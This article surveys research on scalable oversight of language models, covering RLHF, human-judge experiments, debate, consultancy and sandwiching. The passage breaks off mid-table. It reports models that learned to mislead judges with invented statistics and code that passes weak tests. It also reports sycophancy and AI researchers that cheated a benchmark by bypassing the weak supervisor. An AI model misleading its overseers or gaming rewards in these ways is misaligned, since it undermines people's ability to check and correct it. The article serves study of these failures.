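# Human experiments in scalable oversight of language models: testing whether people can detect subtle harms

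## What scalable oversight is and which harms it is meant to catch

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks where unaided people cannot reliably judge the work. Its methods give a human judge help, usually from another AI system, in noticing faults that people tend to miss, such as a false date in a fluent summary or an argument that leaves out the evidence against it. Developers use these judgements to train language models, so they affect more than the answer being judged.

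### Where human judgement enters training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. It can then produce fluent text on almost any subject, but nothing in this stage separates true sentences from merely likely ones. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the example of a model that has seen the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". Such a model may well treat "Leila owns a cat" as a reasonable continuation, whether or not she owns one.

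In the second stage, developers tune the model to do useful work. Where a computer can check the result automatically, as with a sum, no human judge needs to take part. Most of what people ask a chatbot allows no such check. Developers can pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan of Google DeepMind, point out that this is fairly costly and carries no information about how one answer compares with another. Rating answers is easier and cheaper than writing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of that:

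1. The model produces two or more answers to the same request.
2. A human judge marks which answer is better.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judges' preferences and turn them into a score.
4. They then adjust the first model, by trial and error, until its answers earn high scores.

During training, people judge answers only in the second step, but the later steps depend entirely on their judgments. The reward model applies the judges' preferences to far more answers than any person has read, and it can repeat mistakes that the judges make consistently. People also act as judges after training, when a developer evaluates a finished model or monitors one in use.

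### How the term arose and changed

The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists scalable oversight among five practical research problems and explains it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot's designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the designer relies on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug would do well on that check but badly on the long inspection.

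In this version of the problem, the designer can get good judgements, but only a few of them. Amodei and colleagues proposed methods for getting more out of a small number of careful evaluations. In one proposed experiment, the system would receive its reward on only a random 10% of practice runs and would have to learn almost as well as if it had received it on all of them. Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still used the term in this sense. It describes the problem as training a system on sparse human feedback, and treats it as narrower than the general problem of making AI systems do what people want.

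As language models improved, researchers began to use "scalable oversight" for a harder problem. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A larger budget does not solve this problem, because more verdicts from a judge who cannot tell a sound proof from a flawed one add little.

Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight". *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that "scalable" could also refer to checking a very large number of outputs, whereas the company's researchers mean strengthening the judge. Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for amplified oversight, under which feedback on an output should be as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind the output and had unlimited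 opportunity to reflect. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the aim more practically as enabling weak overseers to give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Outside the company, the two names are often used interchangeably, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one field.

The older worry about scarce human attention remains, though. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. These self-reported figures don't show how much of that code anyone has read. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They argue that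 volume may overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

### DeepMind's statement of the aim

A 2022 DeepMind hiring notice gives one of the clearest accounts of what scalable oversight is for. The company was recruiting for its Alignment Team, which developed ways to make AI systems act as their designers wish, and its Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on making those methods work for the strongest models. The second team aimed to make highly capable systems do what people want even when people have trouble knowing what that is. In practice, this meant removing subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour that people would normally miss, either because human reasoning is fallible or because the system is very good at what it does.

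The notice starts from the two-stage recipe of pretraining and tuning on human judgements, and names three ways in which it could go wrong. The judgements could be flawed. The system's reasoning could be hidden, so that nobody knows why it gave a good answer. And a system that reasons well today could still fail in a situation that training never covered. The team's plan has a part for each:

- **Help the human supervisor.** Experts, peers and the wider public offer advice, while the AI system explains its behaviour, cites evidence and argues against itself when it is wrong.
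- **Make explanations match the real reasoning.** The explanation that the supervisor reads should reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers can pursue this by having the system reason explicitly, or by examining the network's internal workings.
- **Search for rare failures.** Testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour that ordinary use would not bring out, a practice known as red teaming.

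According to the notice, no part is enough alone. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend which loan applications to accept. If the bank only asks for explanations, the system may make a decision first and then produce a plausible justification, so the loan officer checks the justification rather than the actual reasoning. If the bank obtains a faithful record of the reasoning but gives the officer no help with it, the record may be useless because it could run to terabytes. With both a faithful record and help, the officer can assess ordinary applications but may never see the unusual one on which the system goes badly wrong. Red teaming could find that application, but the testers need the help and the faithful explanations to recognise the failure.

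The first part of the plan has produced the methods that human experiments mostly test. Three of them recur in the literature.

A critique is a description of an output's faults that a model writes for the judge. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. A critique could direct the judge to a few suspect lines, and the judge would then only have to decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

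In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner, so each AI has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend. Experiments with human judges have so far given mixed results.

In consultancy, a single adviser with no opponent argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned, and that answer is wrong about half the time. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison, to learn how well judges do when they hear a persuasive case without a rebuttal.

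All of this depends on how people use the help, since a judge may ignore a good critique or believe a bad one. That explains why the AI laboratory that posted the notice was looking for cognitive scientists and did not require them to know any machine learning. They would design and lead experiments, some with only human participants and some with people and models together.

A hiring notice shows only intentions, and scalable oversight is still mostly a research programme. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team spends most of its effort on empirical work on debate, which it had not yet published as of July 2026. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

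### Two kinds of subtle harm

The notice also invited applicants who cared about the harms that Weidinger and colleagues had catalogued, if they wanted to remove those harms "even in subtle cases which humans have difficulty detecting". The catalogue, also from DeepMind, contains 21 risks in six areas, ranging from discrimination and leaks of private data to environmental harm. Two of the areas differ in a way that is important for designing experiments.

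One such harm is misinformation, which starts with an error in the output. A tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out, and it answers one month when her lease requires two. She may not notice the error, but anyone with the lease can confirm it. An experimenter can therefore collect such answers, withhold the correct ones from participants, and count how often participants catch the errors.

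Subtle bias is also a fault in the output, but it is harder to check for. A chatbot's summary of a job application may look fair until someone changes the applicant's name and compares the two summaries. A judge who reads one summary at a time has little chance of finding the bias.

The other area is what Weidinger and colleagues call human-computer interaction harms, which are effects on the user. They describe people who overestimate a chatbot because it seems human and then rely on it unsafely, and conversations that create new ways to manipulate people. For example, a man might ask a chatbot about his household budget every week and get a sound answer each time. After a year, he might no longer look at his bank statements or be able to tell whether an answer is sound. Inspecting the answers would not reveal this, so a researcher would have to study the man, preferably by comparing him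 with similar people who had managed without the chatbot.

Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin made this sort of comparison in randomised experiments with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues cite their finding that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. A reviewer who looked only at the finished programs could have missed the loss.

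Evidence of harmful effects on users has generally lagged behind evidence of false statements. Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". In the later version of their taxonomy that *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces, the spread of false information is labelled observed, while over-reliance on human-like systems and the manipulation of users are labelled anticipated. The labels reflect what researchers had documented when the taxonomy was written, so they are weak evidence of how common these harms are now.

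Each of the two kinds of harm can make the other worse. Weidinger and colleagues warn that people may trust a model too much if it is usually right, and a person who has stopped checking will miss the next wrong answer about a lease. But critique and debate mainly target faults in the output. Shah and colleagues define the goal of amplified oversight as good feedback on a single input and its output, and a judge given only one exchange cannot detect a habit that formed over a year.

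### Why a fault can go unnoticed

Sometimes the judge lacks the knowledge to spot a harm, as when the tenant does not have her lease in front of her or a reader with no medical training reads a wrong dose. Effort alone will not help, because the judge needs outside information. When Jain and colleagues let people search the web while checking sentences written by an AI system, individual verdicts were still right only about three-quarters of the time.

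Time is a separate constraint. Even an expert lawyer with all the knowledge needed to check the enormous contract would take a very long time to do it. Shi and colleagues observe that outputs become longer and more complex with each generation of models, and that people who judge them under time pressure make errors that the models then learn in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) measure speed, accuracy and throughput but pay too little attention to the mental effort that supervision requires.

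Judges with enough knowledge and time can still reason badly. Shah and colleagues list several psychological biases that probably affect people who rate AI answers, including a tendency to favour answers that agree with their own views. They also suggest that tired or unmotivated raters may assume that longer answers are better. Such biases push many judges in the same direction, so adding more judges does not cancel them out.

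The last cause is that a wrong answer can be confident, well organised and come with plausible replies to the obvious objections. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about the case in which a system has information that would show its answer to be false but gives the answer anyway, in a form that survives human scrutiny. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to mislead, because RLHF adjusts a model towards answers that judges approve of, and judges can approve of a convincing error as much as a correct answer.

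## Why training on human approval leaves the errors people miss

Training on judges' approval removes the errors they catch much faster than the ones they miss.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 correctly, 300 with an obvious mistake and 100 with a subtle one. Judges approve 95% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the subtly wrong ones. The developer discards the rejected answers and trains the model to imitate the approved ones.

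| Kind of answer | Before | Approval rate | Kept | Share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 95% | 570 | 84% |
| Obviously wrong | 300 | 10% | 30 | 4% |
| Subtly wrong | 100 | 80% | 80 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 68% | 680 | 100% |

Training has removed most of the mistakes that judges knew how to catch, so errors have fallen from 40% of the model's answers to about 16%. But subtle mistakes now make up about 73% of the errors, up from 25%. Equally skilled judges would therefore accept 61% of the new model's wrong answers, up from 28%.

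The developer can repeat the process. Each round changes the share of every kind of answer by the same rule:

new share = old share × (approval rate for that kind ÷ average approval rate)

In the first round, judges approve answers with subtle errors more often than the average answer (80% against 68%), so their share of answers grows from 10% to about 12%. By the second round, most of the obvious errors have gone and the average approval rate is 89%. Judges now approve answers with subtle errors less often than average, so their share falls to about 10.5%, then to 9% after a third round. Almost all of the remaining errors are subtle, but they gradually become less common.

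The share of subtle errors keeps growing over repeated rounds only if judges approve them more often than correct answers. That could happen where the truth is complicated or unwelcome. For example, the correct answer to a tenant's question about her notice period might be that it depends on a clause in her lease, while a wrong answer might be a specific date. If correct answers outnumbered subtly wrong ones six to one at the start, and judges approved 80% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones in each round, the wrong ones would outnumber the correct ones after eleven rounds.

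Real training could make the problem worse than it is in this example. The example only filters answers, whereas RLHF adjusts the model towards whatever earns a high score, so the model can learn to present a mistake more convincingly, turning an obvious error into a subtle one.

The score also comes from a reward model, which predicts the judges' approval imperfectly, so some answers score well with the reward model but not with people. One system learned to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap but were barely readable, as anyone who looked at them could see. Models used as judges in place of people have exploitable weaknesses too. An answer that exploits a weakness the reward model learned from people is a harder problem, because a human check will not catch it either.

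### The 2024 experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real judges. The researchers compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks for which they had the correct answers.

In the reading task, the model was given a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set (34 tests on average).

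The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other was more general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the judges' habits instead. In a pilot study, people had checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average. The programming model therefore earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

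The judges were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

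| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three, although judges approved of the trained models more often. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the rise.

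Wen and colleagues also checked other explanations for the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible participants could not have produced it. The judges had not become lazier either, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

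### Objections to the set-up

The result was widely cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on it but became suspicious of the training. Using the original code for the reading task with the general reward, they reproduced the rise in reward and slight fall in accuracy. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

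They traced this to missing information. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable for the model during training. The reward model never saw the passage. In terms of the worked example, it could not approve correct answers more often than wrong ones, so selection could not raise accuracy and could only favour arguments that sounded good.

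Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with staying around 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

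The original team defended both choices in a reply printed with an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot do without it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They accepted that the line between an unintended effect and an engineered one is debatable.

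That defence is only partly convincing. Real judges are often short of time, but a developer would not normally train a model on questions the model has no means of answering, and the original paper did not mention that it had done this. But the critique covers only one of the three set-ups in any depth. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues thought these faults were unlikely to explain most of the effect there.

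They did not repeat the human part of the study, and its finding about judges still stands. People who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from the other. How often normal training produces such a model is in doubt. The experiment also used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, so its percentages are not estimates for current systems.

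### What makes a wrong answer pass

The judges' explanations in the 2024 experiment suggest how training changed the reading model's arguments. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but before training it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and after training it was more convincing. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The untrained model also tended to contradict itself, for example by arguing first for one answer and then for the other. The trained model argued more consistently for the wrong answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

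The trained programs had fewer clearly separated parts and more tangled logic. Judges who could not follow the code tested it instead, and incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but looked worse to the judges because its mistake was easy to find.

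Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. They also describe a model that was trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site and learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked more broadly at how people assess chatbot answers. Evaluators rated several anonymised models over three rounds. Fluent language, clear structure and plausible citations often hid deeper faults, and evaluators tended to conflate whether an answer was correct, whether it was relevant and whether its sources supported it. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features. Readers who don't follow up a citation may feel reassured by it without having checked the answer.

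The study describes these habits better than it measures their causes. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they could not separate the effect of harder material from the effect of a new form. They also did not vary formality or citations while holding everything else constant, so the study can't show how much either contributes.

### Flattering advice

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has led to misleading behaviour in commercial products, but they attribute it to feedback from users rather than paid judges. A user has a personal stake in the answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding after an argument, and it replies that he did what was right for him. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and any harm would come from what the man does next.

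Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its users, flatter them or endorse their actions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts where forum members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

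They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined that they were in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was about half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where feeling in the right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken its effect.

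The imagined disputes come closer to showing harm, because outsiders had already judged that the person was at fault. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers mostly recorded what people intended to do, not what they later did. Every participant received either approval or criticism, so the experiments show that the two kinds of advice have different effects, but not whether flattering advice leaves people worse off than no advice.

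*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who received no advice. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how to revise a probability. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

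The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, and it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed before or alongside the study, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

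Extra sycophancy weakened this shift away from people's initial leaning. The choices of people who used the more flattering chatbot were not significantly more or less polarised than those of people who decided alone, so it is unclear whether any of the shift remained. In both this study and that of Cheng and colleagues, more flattery moved people towards what they already thought, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. A chatbot also supplies facts and considerations that the user had overlooked, which outweighed the ordinary chatbot's flattery in these economic decisions. They may count for less in a family quarrel, where the chatbot gets only one side's account.

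### What users prefer and what they notice

If users gave higher ratings to advice that misled them, training on those ratings would produce more such advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to return to it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same model on everyday tasks. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. The researchers first tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly pressed it to change them. The accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

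In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered their extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The evidence suggests that people rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing with them, but not that they always want more flattery. Current models may already provide about as much as users like.

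Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often participants changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest effect. The results show that approval and accuracy can diverge, but they don't show that anyone was harmed.

Whether people notice sycophancy seems to depend on how researchers ask. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire about a chatbot's behaviour. They scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, which is a very large gap. But its questions were directly about behaviours such as uncritical agreement, so participants knew what to look for.

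People notice much less when they are busy with a problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority could not tell the two response styles apart. Participants attributed differences between the replies to the task or to how they had worded their questions. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had correctly contradicted a misconception they still held. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on those who saw their adviser as more objective.

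### Persuasion

Chatbots can persuade users to change their views, as well as strengthen existing views through sycophancy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive leading models are in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes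 of up to £1,000.

The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Coaching that let debaters practise against the AI reduced its lead over them but did not eliminate it.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of material the AI can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This result is stronger evidence about length than the judges' comments in the 2024 experiment because the researchers changed length deliberately, though they changed speed at the same time.

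The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Average donations were 6.6 pence higher after talking to a canvasser than after an unrelated chat, and 21.3 pence higher after talking to the AI.

These effects are not harmful in themselves. A donation to a children's charity may be a good outcome, and reasonable people disagree about the policies. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments show what it can do when asked, not what it does by default. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.

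The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The participants were giving their own opinions and not trying to catch errors, so judges asked to catch errors might do better. But rewarding a system for changing these participants' minds would have done little to favor true claims over false ones.

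## Why oversight methods have to be tested on people, and when a model can replace them

The judges in these experiments had no second AI system to point out problems with the first one's answer. Scalable oversight would give them that or some other form of help. Researchers run experiments with people because whether this help improves the judges' verdicts depends on the judges as well as on the machine.

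### The argument for human experiments

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An oversight method for human judges works only if it makes their verdicts more accurate.
2. That happens only if the machine supplies useful help and the judges use it well.
3. How well people use a given kind of help is a fact about people. Theory does not settle it, and neither do tests in which every participant is a machine.
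4. So nobody knows whether such a method works until someone has tried it on people.

Suppose a model writes 200 answers, half of them with a subtle error. A critic model objects to 80 of the faulty answers and, by mistake, to 30 of the sound ones. A judge who believes every objection will reject 80 faulty answers and 30 sound ones. A judge who checks each objection might reject 70 faulty answers and 5 sound ones. A judge who finds the critiques tedious and stops reading them will do no better than without the critic. The critic is the same in all three cases, so a developer can't predict the result by testing the critic alone.

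Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, applied this reasoning to debate. They imagined a person choosing a holiday with two AI advisers, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The Alaska adviser objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali adviser replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but can follow the exchange and check the claim. Irving and Askell hoped, as a hypothesis, that under such scrutiny the most convincing argument would also be true and useful.

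Debate could fail if judges reward the debater that confirms their prejudices, because training would then produce more such arguments. Irving and Askell therefore described debate as an amplifier that makes strong judges better and weak judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere between. They offered the threshold only as an intuition, so an experiment would have to show where it lies and whether ordinary people are above it.

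In 2019 such an experiment could not use AI debaters, because no AI system could hold a serious argument. Much safety research used video games and simple simulated worlds, where problems with human judgement might never appear. Irving and Askell proposed using people in place of the AI. Two human debaters would argue before a human judge, under the rules that AI debaters would one day follow, and everyone would know that no machine was involved. When OpenAI announced the paper, Irving and Askell said the company was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

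Language models can now take part in debates themselves, but the proposal is still useful. *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, recommends having people stand in for models in methods that models cannot yet carry out. It also cites OpenAI's early trials with human debaters, which showed that the rules of debate let dishonest debaters win by using ambiguous language or by building arguments whose flaw was very hard to find.

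Psychologists already know a great deal about human judgement, but that doesn't make the third premise too strong. A researcher can know that people have biases without knowing which ones will matter most when a chatbot is involved. For example, most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed were wrong about which way an ordinary chatbot would push people.

### Objections

Human studies are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 690 people to obtain 507 usable responses, but collected more than 75,000 decisions from models. Cost also limits the number of participants, and therefore how small a difference a study can detect. With 90 people in each of two conditions, a researcher can expect to notice a difference of about 20 percentage points in accuracy but will usually miss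 one of 5. Researchers therefore have good reason to choose carefully what to test on people, but the expense is not evidence that a cheaper judge would behave in the same way.

The participants are also rarely the people a developer will eventually use as judges. Someone earning a few pounds on a survey website may read less carefully than a trained rater, and knows less about medicine than a doctor who reviews medical answers, so their accuracy is a poor estimate of how well the rater or doctor would do. Researchers can recruit people who resemble the eventual judges, but this raises the cost again. Replacing participants with a model makes the mismatch harder to assess, because nobody knows in advance which human habits the model shares.

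The argument for testing on people is weaker when a computer can score the work automatically. If a complete set of tests shows whether a program is correct, researchers don't need to find out whether a person can tell. But few sets of tests are complete, and the programming model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to pass the two tests it was rewarded for passing. Tasks with an automatic score are still useful to oversight researchers, who can hide the score from the judge and use it to check the judge's verdicts.

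The argument also applies only to methods meant for human judges. If a developer plans to use a particular model as the judge, that model is the right one to test. The harder case is a model that stands in for people during research.

### When a weaker model plays the non-expert

Oversight researchers often use sandwiching, in which the AI system knows more than the non-expert human judges but less than experts who can check the result. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker model replaces the human judges. It answers a set of questions alone, then again with help from a stronger model, and the researchers compare both sets of responses with the correct answers. An experiment that would take weeks with people can finish in hours, so researchers can try dozens of variations.

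*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is an influential early example. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), says that it extended debate research to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, and that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in experiments where the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues report that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did little better than asking the judge for an answer directly. Debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

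Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate does help a model judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The researchers scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

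Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no detectable effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less with a critic than without one, tending to summarise the objections as if they were evidence. With only five pairings, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from the effect of the models' general ability.

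The finding supports the second premise, because whether the same kind of help worked depended partly on what the judge did with it. It does not show whether a tired human reviewer would check an objection or merely repeat it. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave the model judges most of the benefit. This suggests a simpler method to try on people.

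A model judge's score can also improve while the judge does almost no judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used difficult science and general-knowledge questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the new method, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the new method and 49.2% with debate.

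But the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. For that judge, the result almost entirely reflects how often the advisers agreed on the right answer. Always believing the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than the new method. The experiment gives useful evidence about how advisers should talk to each other, but it can't show whether people would notice when two confident advisers had agreed on a wrong answer.

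In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI systems did the research as well. A weak model again stood in for the human supervisor, and this time a stronger model was trained on the weak model's imperfect answers. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the stronger model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five more days on the problem and closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

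Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (94%), but less well on coding (47%). It gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. Some of the automated researchers also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

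That shortcut raised a score meant to measure supervision without using any supervision. The faster researchers can tune a method against a stand-in, the more chances the method has to score well in this way. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

### Debates judged by both people and models

Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and pictures of black holes. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then given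 up.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The human judges were native English speakers from the research website Prolific, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each judge chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and then chose again. In the consultancy condition, the adviser was a single copy of the same model, which the participant could question.

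| Human judges | Correct at first | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
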